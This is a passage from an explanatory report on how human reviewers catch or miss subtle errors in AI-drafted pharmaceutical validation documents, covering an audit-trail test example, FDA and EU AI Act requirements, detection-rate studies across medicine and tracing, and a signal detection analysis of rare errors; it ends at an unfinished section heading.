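# How Human Reviewers Catch or Miss Subtle Errors in AI-Generated Validation Output

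## What is a reviewer of AI-generated validation output supposed to catch?

Computerised system validation is how a regulated company shows, in writing, that a computer system does what the company needs. Drug makers validate the software that stores laboratory results, controls production equipment and collects clinical trial data. *Computerized System Validation*, a page from the Association of Clinical Research Professionals (ACRP), cites ICH E6(R3), the international guideline on clinical trials, which defines validation as a process of establishing and documenting that a system can consistently meet its specified requirements, from design until the company takes it out of use.

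Validation produces many documents, mostly test cases, traceability matrices and assessments of test evidence. Together, these three types are the *validation output*, which a qualified person must review and approve. Some companies now let AI write the drafts, which are fluent and mostly right, and that makes the remaining errors hard to see.

Frank Henrichmann is a consultant who chairs the steering committee of GAMP (Good Automated Manufacturing Practice), the validation guidance that the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) publishes. In the interview *Building Trust In AI For Computerized System Validation* (Henrichmann and O'Connell, 2026), Jon O'Connell of the trade publisher Life Science Connect asked him how to train a team to review AI output critically and not rubber-stamp it. *Rubber-stamping* means approving output without an examination that could have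 found an error. Henrichmann called this the hardest problem in the field and said training alone will not solve it, because the problem comes from process design and working conditions.

### From requirement to signature

Suppose a laboratory buys a system to store its test results for batches of a drug. The people who will use the system list their requirements, including "the system shall have an audit trail". An audit trail is an automatic log of who created, changed or deleted a record, and when. Without it, an analyst could overwrite a failing result and leave no trace, and a bad batch could reach patients.

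The validation team next assesses the risk by considering what would happen if the function failed and whether anyone would notice. A silent change to a test result is serious and hard to spot, so the team plans to test the audit trail thoroughly and features such as menu colours very little. GAMP 5, the current guidance, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on software for making medical devices both scale effort to risk in this way.

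Somebody then writes a test case, a script that lists the tester's steps and the expected result. For example, the tester might use an analyst's account to change a stored result from 98.1 to 99.4, and the log should then show both values, the analyst's name and the time. The tester carries out the steps and attaches test evidence, often screenshots or an extract of the log. A person then judges whether the evidence shows that the system meets the requirement.

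A large system can have hundreds of requirements, so the team keeps a traceability matrix, a table that links each requirement to the tests that verify it. *Computer System Validation (CSV)*, from the training company ComplianceOnline, describes the matrix's purpose as leaving no gaps in the validation. At the end, a reviewer goes through the package and signs it, and the laboratory starts using the system. Any error still in the package may stay there until an inspection, an incident or a later change reveals it.

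### What AI drafts today

AI can now draft most of these documents. According to Henrichmann, a tool drafts a test case from the approved requirement, the functional and design specifications, the risk assessment, the system configuration, and the company's own templates and terminology. It also uses earlier validation packages, test cases for comparable systems, past defect records, and operating procedures. Without this company-specific material, even a very strong model produces a generic draft. From these inputs, the tool determines what to verify and how deeply, then writes the preconditions, steps, expected results, and pass criteria.

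Other tools, which Henrichmann calls traceability agents, read all the documents and build the matrix. They look for requirements without a test, identifiers that do not match, and requirements that someone changed without updating the tests. He considers upkeep after changes the biggest gain. He knows of no system that carries out an entire validation by itself.

*Building Regulatory Confidence with Human-in-the-Loop AI in Paperless GMP Validation* (Amin, 2026) describes a pilot that used AI to match requirements to tests in anonymised records from past projects. (GMP is good manufacturing practice, the rules for making drugs.) The tool used BERT, a language model from 2018, to turn each requirement and each existing test case into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then computed the cosine similarity of the two lists, a score that approaches 1 as they point in the same direction,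 and shortlisted pairs that scored above 0.75. An expert accepted, modified or rejected each suggestion and added a comment. Quality assurance staff then reviewed only the cases where the model's confidence was low or the risk was high.

For one package of 180 requirements, the tool proposed three candidate tests per requirement. The experts accepted the top candidate in 63% of cases, edited it in 28% and rejected it in 9%, and the time to write a set of documents fell from 10.1 hours to 6.0. The saving is plausible, and a current model would probably make better suggestions than BERT. But the acceptance rate doesn't show how many of the roughly 113 accepted tests were adequate to their requirements. A similarity score can't show this either, because a test can closely resemble a requirement in meaning and still check very little of it. When Amin hid the cards that explained the tool's reasoning,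 acceptance fell by 11 percentage points. Amin takes this as a sign that the cards give reviewers confidence, but that confidence is useful only if the suggestions were good.

Use of such tools is still patchy. *AI Needs Human Oversight To Better GMP Documentation* (Anderson, 2026) reports a poll of the audience at an online industry event, in which 16% said their organisation used AI or automation in manufacturing documentation with formal governance and human review, and 28% said it was piloting limited, low-risk uses. The question covered all manufacturing documentation, not just validation, and people who attend an event on the subject are not a random sample.

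### The audit trail that nobody tested

Henrichmann's example of a subtle error starts from the requirement quoted above, "the system shall have an audit trail". An AI tool will readily write a plausible test to confirm that an audit trail exists. The tester opens the log, sees entries in it and records a pass. A traceability agent finds the words "audit trail" in both the requirement and the test and links them, and the matrix shows full coverage.

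Nobody has tested the properties the laboratory wanted from the log. One is completeness, which means that every creation, change and deletion leaves an entry, including those made through an import or by an administrator. Another is immutability, which a tester would check by trying to edit the log or switch it off. A third is attribution, which means that each entry identifies the person who acted rather than an account shared by the whole shift. A log could lack all three and still pass the test. Henrichmann describes the resulting matrix as "formally perfect but substantively empty".

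The case distinguishes two kinds of error. A *structural error* is an error of form that can be checked against a source, such as a missing link or a wrong identifier. A *substantive error* is an error of content in a document that looks complete, such as a test that does not test what the requirement demands. In Henrichmann's experience, AI makes the structure of validation output more accurate because a tool avoids the slips people make when maintaining a spreadsheet over many months. The substance does not become more accurate unless the company designs a review aimed at the depth of the testing.

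He draws a similar distinction between kinds of output, based on what he calls certainty, meaning how far someone can derive the output objectively from source evidence and reproduce it independently. It has nothing to do with how confident the AI sounds. Completeness checks, lists of missing references, traceability statistics and the reformatting of approved text are all derivable, and he is "quite relaxed" about them. Whether test evidence is adequate, whether a deviation matters, and whether the developers have really implemented a requirement are conclusions that require interpretation, and he thinks human effort on them has to increase when AI writes the drafts.

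A single table row can contain both a derivable fact and a conclusion. Suppose a row links requirement 47 to test 112. The link's existence is derivable, and a short program can confirm it. The claim that test 112 is a good enough test of requirement 47 is a conclusion. A reviewer who checks only that the row is complete has done what a program could have done and has not assessed whether the test is good enough.

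The audit-trail error is also hard to find, even for an attentive reviewer. A reviewer who compares the test with the requirement word by word will find that they agree, because the requirement calls for an audit trail and the test checks for one. To see the problem, the reviewer needs information from outside the two documents, such as the risk assessment, or knowledge of how analysts use the system and what an audit trail is for.

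One could blame whoever wrote such a thin requirement, and Henrichmann largely agrees. He holds that the quality of the input limits the quality of the output, and advises companies to fix their requirements before they buy any tool. He also says that the AI will not point out the missing properties, because nobody asked for them. That is probably too strong for the best current models, which can list what a sound audit trail needs if told to criticise the requirement. But a tool told only to turn requirements into tests has no such instruction, so the reviewer still receives the thin test.

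The reviewer's main job is to catch substantive errors, especially omissions. Structural errors matter too, but software can find most of them.

### What the law requires of the review

FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter, dated 2 April, to a maker of homeopathic drugs. FDA's investigators had found insects and filth in the plant and drugs released without microbiological testing. The firm told them that it had used AI agents to create its product specifications, procedures and master production or control records. FDA wrote that a firm using AI in this way "must review the AI generated documents to ensure they were accurate" and compliant, and that the failure to do so violated 21 CFR 211.22(c).

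That regulation is much older than the technology. *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit*, in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, makes the quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting all procedures or specifications that affect the identity, strength, quality and purity of a drug. This unit, also called the quality unit, is the part of the company with the authority to accept or reject materials and finished drugs. The paragraph does not mention software validation, and a test case for a laboratory system's audit trail is neither a procedure for making a drug nor a specification of one. FDA went further in its instructions to Purolea, which require an authorised person from the quality unit to review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent" if the firm resumes production and uses AI for its manufacturing-practice duties.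 The instructions apply to one firm, but they suggest how FDA would regard unreviewed AI drafts of validation documents elsewhere.

The letter was the fourth from FDA to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes it as the first to cite a drug maker for relying improperly on AI to meet its manufacturing-practice obligations.

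The Purolea case is weaker evidence about subtle errors than some commentary implies. By Hubmayr's account, nobody at the firm reviewed the documents, so the case can't show how reviewers miss errors. *What You're Not Told by AI*, Hubmayr's post on ISPE's blog, nevertheless connects it with reviewers who apply less scrutiny to output that looks complete and authoritative. The case is more useful as an example of an omission. Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, the separate exercise of showing that a manufacturing process reliably yields a good product, and it explained that the AI agent had never told it that the law required this. As Hubmayr notes, a clean and professional procedure can omit something this fundamental without any sign that it is missing.

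FDA requires a review by an authorised person, but neither the letter nor the regulation sets a standard for how many errors that review should find.

The EU's AI Act explicitly names *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal even when available evidence contradicts it. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk AI system must supply it in a way that enables the people overseeing it to remain aware of this tendency, understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system.

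These duties attach to high-risk systems only, and a tool that drafts validation documents is probably not one. The classification rules do not mention such tools, so this is an inference. European Commission's *Article 6* provides two main routes into the category:

- The AI system is itself a product under the EU safety laws that the Act lists in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale.
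- The system's use is among those in Annex III. The law firm Cooley summarises the high-risk areas as including employment, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure.

Drafting test cases for a laboratory database fits neither. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, supports this conclusion. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, excludes systems that serve solely for non-safety aspects of automation or quality control from the definition of a safety component, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Even if a bad test case could eventually harm a patient, the tool would still have to be a component of a listed product, and software that writes documents about a computer system normally is not.

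The duties have not yet begun for the systems that Article 14 does cover. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, according to the amended dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*.

Article 4 of the Act, as amended, already requires every company that provides or deploys AI to take measures that support its staff's AI literacy, though the company need not guarantee any particular level of it. For a drug maker with a drafting tool, the Act therefore mostly encourages training at present, which Henrichmann considers insufficient on its own. The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* also criticizes the Act's approach to high-risk systems, arguing that its focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias.

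### Henrichmann's remedies

Henrichmann argues for changing the process because of how reading AI drafts all day affects a qualified person. Besides automation bias, he names cognitive ease, which makes well-ordered and readable information feel truer, and review fatigue, which comes from assessing large volumes of similar and mostly correct material. Under these conditions, he argues, "a human signature is not automatically a detection control". Research on automation also describes *complacency*, which means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, usually because it has been reliable.

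Henrichmann would start by limiting how much each person reviews. Instead of reviewing everything in full, he wants companies to use risk-based *review triggers*, rules that send some outputs to closer review than others. The approval step should involve *cognitive forcing*, a design that makes people think before they accept a proposal, for example by requiring a short written justification instead of just a click on "approve". Companies should also rotate reviewers and use peer review, because in his view a person's attitude towards automation is one of the strongest predictors of whether errors get corrected. Training comes after these changes. It should teach reviewers the failure modes by name and show them plausible output that lacks substance, so that they learn to slow down when something looks right. Companies should also measure how many errors their reviewers catch and miss, which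 he says many fail to do. He accepts that a second AI can be a valuable check on the first if the two are independent. An *independent review* is one whose misses do not depend on what another reviewer saw, said or missed. Henrichmann calls the psychological effects well documented but gives no figures for any of the remedies, so they remain a practitioner's claims, which evidence may or may not support.

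### Two hundred test cases

An example with made-up numbers helps define the remaining terms. An AI tool drafts 200 test cases for the laboratory system. Software has already removed the structural errors, but 10 test cases still contain a substantive error of the audit-trail kind. A reviewer reads all 200 and finds 6 of the 10.

The *detection rate* is the share of errors in the output that the review finds, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. The other 4 are *escaped errors*, which remain in the output after approval. Correcting the 6 lowers the proportion of faulty test cases from 5% to 2%. If the reviewer also marks 5 sound test cases as wrong, those are *false alarms*, and somebody has to spend time rechecking each one.

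If 10 of 200 drafts are flawed, a reviewer who approves them all without reading them will be right about 190 (95%) but have a detection rate of zero. When most drafts are good, the share of correct decisions gives almost no information about whether the review works.

The laboratory also does not know that there were 10 errors. Its records show 6 corrections, and they would show the same 6 whether the drafts had contained 6 errors or 60. To tell these situations apart, it needs a known number of *seeded errors*, which somebody plants on purpose in known places to measure detection.

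## How often do people miss errors in AI output?

Researchers measure this by planting errors in AI output, or in text they pass off as AI output, and counting how many reviewers catch. In the studies below, detection rates range from about 16% to 82%. Much of that spread seems to come from the kind of error and how well the reviewer knows the subject. None of these experiments used validation output, although some older research on traceability matrices comes close.

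### Checking emissions figures

In the largest experiment, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions and a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which the participant marked correct or incorrect. (Scope 3 covers emissions from a company's value chain, other than its own operations and the electricity it buys.) The researchers wrote the claims themselves, without an AI, so that they could control which ones were wrong, and they copied the kinds of error that language models had made on similar tables.

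The participants were US residents on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They read three screens of instructions and saw two worked examples, and the rules stayed visible at the bottom of every screen. Everyone got the same ten tables. The first three were a treatment in which the claims were either all correct or all wrong. Only the other seven tables counted towards the results, and four of their seven claims were wrong.

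Participants caught 82% of digit errors, such as two confused digits. They caught about 77% of errors in which the claim gave a real value from the wrong cell of the table, and so for the wrong year or scope. They caught 31% of the errors that they could see only by understanding the rules. For instance, the rules exclude a figure that covers only some of a company's facilities, even if it appears under the right heading in the table.

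The first two kinds resemble structural errors, and the third is closer to the audit-trail test. There were four wrong claims and four types of error (counting wrong year and wrong scope separately), so the 31% apparently rests on a single table. It shows the direction of the difference but isn't reliable as a general rate.

People who lacked the necessary knowledge also rejected good output. Only 21% of participants accepted a correct claim about the phone maker BlackBerry. To recognize that it was correct, they had to know that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Beck and colleagues concede that a different report might have suited this group better.

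The experiment had no group that worked without AI claims, so some of the misses may have come from the difficulty of the tables rather than from automation bias.

### Attitude, effort, first impressions and pay

Beck and colleagues also looked at four things that might change how well people check.

One factor was participants' attitude to AI. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had filled in a six-question survey about AI and automation. Those less favourable to AI were more accurate because they let fewer wrong claims through, although they also rejected more correct ones. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. This fits Henrichmann's view that attitude is one of the strongest predictors of whether errors get corrected. But nobody can assign attitudes at random, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that affect accuracy.

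The researchers randomly varied how much effort it took to reject a claim. Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a claim as wrong, and the other half only had to mark it. Those who had to supply a correction rejected fewer claims, missing more errors but raising fewer false alarms. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics found no difference.

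The earlier example of 200 test cases, 10 of them faulty, shows how accuracy could hold up while more errors escaped. If the reviewer becomes ten percentage points less likely to flag each case, faulty or not, one more error escapes, but there are 19 fewer false alarms. The reviewer makes 18 more correct decisions overall but catches fewer errors, which is the purpose of the review. A company creates the same incentive to flag less when it makes reviewers write a fix for every test case they reject but requires nothing when they approve one. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the output and another correct it.

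Participants who first saw three wrong claims did about as well on the remaining seven as those who first saw three right ones. Three examples may be too few to shift an existing belief about AI, or people may have judged each claim on its own. A ten-table task can't reproduce the effect of seeing a tool get things right for six months.

Offering a bonus for accuracy did not help either. Half the participants could earn an extra £0.75, on top of a £1.95 fee, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win. People may also have been trying already, and a bonus may not help someone who doesn't understand the rule.

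Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong claims and 55 on correct ones. They also averaged 55 seconds whether their own answer was right or wrong. A manager could not have identified the missed errors from the time spent on each item alone.

### Physicians checking AI drafts

Physicians reviewing messages to patients are a better comparison for a validation specialist than crowdworkers, who have no professional stake in emissions tables. The physicians know the subject and are responsible for what they send.

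Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained a planted error, either a factual inaccuracy or a potentially harmful omission. The physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one physician fixed all four. According to epocrates' summary, *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 physicians failed to fix each error, so the detection rate for each faulty draft was 25% to 35%. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

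Between 35% and 45% of the 20 physicians, or at most 9, sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least 13 let the error through, so at least 4 edited the draft but left the error in. An edit is therefore poor evidence that a reviewer checked the substance. The same caution applies to the 28% of suggested tests that experts edited in Amin's pilot.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that Biro's physicians caught omissions and false statements at roughly the same rate, although omissions might seem harder to spot. The comparison is weak evidence because it covers only four faulty drafts. Physicians also know fairly well what a reply to a patient should contain, an advantage that a validation reviewer facing an unfamiliar system may not have.

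Junior clinicians caught a smaller share of errors in a September 2026 study described in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026). They looked for hallucinations, or invented statements, in medical information from OpenAI's GPT-4o and caught 15.8% of them. About 13% of the clinicians caught none, and the clinicians did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models hallucinate less, so reviewers now have fewer errors to find, but there is no obvious reason why the remaining ones should be easier to see.

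In contrast, *How vulnerable are doctors to unsafe hallucinatory AI suggestions?* concludes that doctors using a decision-support tool in a physical simulation of an intensive care unit would have stopped most of the unsafe suggestions. An unsafe treatment may stand out to a doctor who is watching the patient's condition, but someone reviewing a test case that checks too little has no similar cue.

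### When the evidence contradicts the label

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, studied how strongly a wrong AI label influences physicians who can see evidence against it. In their first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

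The labels were unrelated to recovery, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Yet the physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, but the physicians' average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other.

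The second experiment, with 118 physicians, used a drug that had no effect, as 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it. The correct rating was zero, but the physicians gave ratings of 67.6 and 47.2. They again treated the "highly sensitive" patients more often, 78% against 37%.

This may be partly because the label affected the evidence physicians saw. A physician who rarely treats one group sees few recoveries after treatment in that group, so the label seems right. Ratings tended to rise with the number of doses a physician had given, most clearly for patients labeled "low sensitivity", but that correlation doesn't prove causation.

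These experiments do not yield a detection rate. Nobody asked the physicians to check the AI or warned them that it might be wrong, and because the disease was invented, they had no knowledge of their own to rely on. Vinas and colleagues accept that some deference to the AI could be reasonable in that position. The final ratings are harder to excuse, because by then each physician had seen 60 outcomes.

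Attitudes to AI had no significant effect in the first experiment, and the researchers dropped the question from the second. This conflicts with Beck and colleagues' finding. But the first experiment had a much smaller sample than theirs, and its result for favourable attitudes was fairly close to significance (p = 0.073), so it could have missed a moderate effect. One large study of non-experts supports Henrichmann's claim about attitude, but the one test on professionals does not.

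### Radiologists and experience

A 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues used to be the standard reference on this subject. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment. In it, 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into the usual categories of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions from a supposed AI. Of the 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct in about 20% of cases, moderately experienced ones in 25% and very experienced ones in 46%.

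A radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still pick another wrong category, so these percentages probably understate how often radiologists noticed an error. According to Sánchez, the evidence that wrong AI advice harms readers' performance comes from small or non-randomised studies.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI markings and once without. Some markings pointed to an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with the false markings. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. The AI clearly caused these drops, because the same people had read the same scans without it. But the counts imply only three readers at each experience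 level.

People who accept some of an AI's mistakes can still do better with it than without it, if it is right often enough. Sánchez also reports on MASAI, a randomised trial with almost 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and screen-reading work fell by 44%. Whether this holds for validation output depends on how good the company's human-written test cases were before it used AI, which few companies have measured.

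### The figures side by side

| Study | Task | Reviewers | Share of items wrong | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | Checking supposed AI readings of emissions tables | 2,784 online participants | 4 of 7 (57%) | 82% for digits, 77% for wrong cells, 31% for errors against the rules |
| Biro and colleagues, in PcMED Project and epocrates | Editing AI-drafted replies to patients | 20 primary care physicians | 4 of 18 (22%) | 33% on average |
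| September 2026 study, in Ashoo | Finding hallucinations in medical information | Junior clinicians | Not given | 15.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, in Sánchez | Categorising mammograms with AI suggestions | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 (30%) | 20% to 46% correct despite a wrong suggestion, rising with experience |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | Reading brain scans with false AI markings | 9 readers | Apparently 10 of 20 (50%) | 23% to 63% rated unremarkable despite the marking, rising with experience |
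| Vinas and colleagues | Treating patients under meaningless AI labels | 105 and 118 physicians | All labels uninformative | Not measured |

### Why the figures differ

The emissions experiment is still the clearest evidence on how the type of error affects detection, because the same people checked every type under the same conditions. Its results imply that companies that automate their structural checks should expect their reviewers' measured detection rates to fall. A plain average over the four types gives a rate of about 67%. If software removed the digit and wrong-cell errors before the review, only the errors against the rules would remain, and the rate would drop to 31% even if reviewers read just as carefully.

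Expertise helps when it is in the subject under review. It at least partly protected the most experienced radiologists, but Biro's physicians still missed two thirds of the errors while working in their own field. Knowledge of AI is a different kind of expertise. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the AI's advice contained planted errors.

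The share of wrong items was high in these experiments, between 22% and 57% where known, because researchers need that many errors to get usable numbers from a short session. Real output usually has fewer errors, but how many fewer depends on whether one counts by sentence or by document. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes, with a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. Fox and colleagues cite a check of 565 notes from three commercial products, in which 31.3% had at least one verified failure. These results are compatible, since if each sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, about 26% of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one. Validation reviewers sign whole documents, so the rate per document is the relevant one for them.

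People may also search differently when errors are common. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read, without AI, a set of examinations that contained far more cancers than usual. They had a markedly higher detection rate than the radiologists who had assessed the same examinations in routine screening, but also raised markedly more false alarms. If validation reviewers behave the same way, they will catch a smaller share of errors in a package with 5% faulty test cases than in an experiment with 50%.

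That comparison involves two differences, since the radiologists in the study saw more cancers and also knew they were in a study. None of the experiments above seems to have compared reviewers who expected planted errors with reviewers who didn't. Someone who suspects a test probably reads more closely than someone clearing a backlog. But some people may try less hard in a simulation because no patient suffers if they miss something. The first effect seems likely to be larger, in which case the published detection rates overstate how often reviewers catch errors in daily work, but this is a guess.

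### The closest evidence on validation documents

No known published study reports how often people catch errors in test cases or assessments of test evidence drafted by AI. The closest research is on traceability matrices, which software engineers were generating automatically long before large language models.

*Second-Guessing in Tracing Tasks Considered Harmful?* (Chitre, Hayes and Dekhtyar, 2018) describes two earlier experiments in which analysts judged each link in a machine-made matrix and corrected what they thought was wrong. Analysts who started with a poor matrix tended to improve it considerably, while those who started with an accurate one tended to make it worse by removing true links and adding false ones. *Automating Requirements Traceability* (2018) makes the weaker claim that people "do not necessarily improve" accurate matrices.

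This need not mean that the analysts with good matrices were careless. Let *w* be the share of items that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly flags. Suppose the reviewer repairs every error found and spoils every correct item flagged. The review then removes a share *w* × *d* of errors and adds a share (1 − *w*) × *f*, so it helps only if

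*w* × *d* > (1 − *w*) × *f*.

With 5% of items wrong and a detection rate of 60%, as in the 200-test-case example, *f* has to stay below about 3.2%, or 6 of the 190 sound test cases. The reviewer in that example flagged 5 of those. If all 5 had been spoiled, the review would have reduced the number of faulty test cases only from 10 to 9. If half of the drafts had been wrong, the same reviewer could have spoiled more than half of the good ones and still reduced the total number of errors. In practice, a false alarm usually leads to a second look, which limits the damage. But as the drafts get better, careless corrections cancel a larger share of the review's gains.

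*Automating Requirements Traceability* points out that missing links are also harder to find than false ones. An analyst can reject a false link by reading one requirement and one test, but finding a missing link requires searching the pairs that the tool did not propose. A system with 180 requirements and 300 test cases has 54,000 possible pairs.

In activity logs from another early study, analysts tended to be wrong when they took unusually long over a link or went back and reversed a decision, though there were too few data for statistical significance. Slow decisions were probably wrong more often because difficult links take longer and also produce more errors, so the finding may not contradict Henrichmann's advice that reviewers should learn to slow down. In the emissions experiment's regression, more time on the task was associated with higher accuracy.

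Chitre and colleagues tested pop-up warnings against both habits on 14 software engineering students. The nine who got warnings produced matrices containing 96% of the true links on average, compared with 77.6% for the five who didn't. Even in the group with warnings, only 15.6% of the links in the finished matrix were true. The results are also hard to reconcile, because everyone started from the same matrix and the group without warnings reportedly had the larger change in true links, yet it ended up with a smaller share of them. Several students in that group never finished, which makes the two groups even harder to compare. Chitre and colleagues call the study preliminary, and its results support only tentative conclusions.

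Tracing studies use the documents most similar to those in validation, but their analysts mostly decided whether a requirement and another item belong together. In the audit-trail example, the requirement and the test do belong together, but the test is inadequate. The best available comparison for that kind of error is the 31% from the emissions experiment, whose participants had learned the rules a few minutes earlier. An experienced validation specialist may do better, but the physicians in Biro's study, who had years of training in their own subject, caught only about a third of the planted errors.

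## Why do competent reviewers approve output that is wrong?

The physicians who sent faulty replies to patients knew their subject, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Research on human error suggests four other causes: errors are rare, the tool has been reliable, reviewers see the tool's answer before forming their own, and the text reads well. Each would lead to a different pattern of misses, which can help in choosing a remedy.

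### Rare errors

People who look for something rare often miss it when it is there. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) by having people search images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

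Professionals show the effect too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarises a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which radiologists missed 30% of cancers during clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. Harder cases can't explain that gap, although the radiologists may also have behaved differently because they were in a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar results for airport screeners and for drivers watching for hazards.

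People are also more likely to miss kinds of targets that rarely appear. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

If 5% of the test cases in a package are faulty, errors are far more common there than targets are in baggage checks or cancer screening. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of targets in those settings well below 1%. But the 5% may include many kinds of fault. A test that overlooks shared accounts might appear only once in several thousand cases, and a reviewer who is good at finding the common faults could still miss it.

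If reviewers miss errors because errors are rare, it should not matter whether a person or an AI wrote the drafts. The share of errors that reviewers catch should also fall each time the drafting tool improves.

### How an ideal reviewer can miss 89% of errors

Signal detection theory explains why rarity can have this effect even on a reviewer who makes the best possible use of the evidence. Suppose we write how suspicious each test case seems to the reviewer as a score. Sound test cases score 0 on average and faulty ones score d′ ("d prime"), with a standard deviation of 1 around each average. The larger d′ is, the better the reviewer can tell the two apart.

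The scores of faulty and sound items overlap, so the reviewer needs a criterion and calls any item that scores above it faulty. *Beyond detection rate* defines a hit as a faulty item above the criterion, a miss as a faulty item below it, and a false alarm as a sound item above it.

The best criterion depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. Let *q* be the share of items that are faulty, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Flagging an item is worthwhile if the probability that it is faulty, times *M*, exceeds the probability that it is sound, times *F*. For two bell curves of equal width, the criterion that minimises the total cost is

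*x** = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[((1 − *q*)/*q*) × (*F*/*M*)].

If half the items are faulty and both mistakes are equally serious, the logarithm is zero. With an illustrative d′ of 1.5, the criterion is then 0.75, halfway between the average scores of sound and faulty items. About 77% of faulty items and 23% of sound ones score above it.

If only 5% of items are faulty, (1 − *q*)/*q* is 19 and its logarithm is 2.94. The criterion rises to 0.75 + 2.94/1.5 = 2.71, and only 11% of faulty items exceed it. The reviewer's eyesight, knowledge and diligence have not changed, but most moderately suspicious items are now sound, so flagging them would cause more mistakes than it prevents.

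| Share faulty | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Errors caught | Sound items flagged | Result for 200 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 77% | 23% | 77 of 100 errors caught, 23 false alarms |
| 5% | Equal | 11% | 0.3% | About 1 of 10 errors caught, 1 false alarm |
| 5% | 19 times | 77% | 23% | About 8 of 10 errors caught, 43 false alarms |

In the middle row, the ideal reviewer makes about 9.5 wrong decisions on average, compared with 10 for someone who approves everything unread. A company that scores reviewers by their share of correct decisions counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so it rewards them for approving nearly everything. Counting a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm exactly offsets the rarity of errors and brings the catch rate back to 77%, but it also produces 43 false alarms.

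The same arithmetic gives a d′ of about 2.2 for the reviewer in the earlier example, who found 6 of 10 errors and flagged 5 of 190 sound test cases. That reviewer's criterion would be ideal if a miss were about three times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is surely too low if an error in the package could lead to the release of a bad batch.

Telling reviewers to be more suspicious only shifts their criterion for flagging an error, so it increases both hits and false alarms. Raising d′, their ability to distinguish wrong output from correct output, avoids this trade-off. If d′ is 2.5, 5% of outputs are wrong, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the ideal reviewer would catch 53% of the errors and raise only one or two false alarms per 200 outputs. Knowing the system better could raise d′, as could having the risk assessment next to the test.

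### Stricter criterion or wandering mind?

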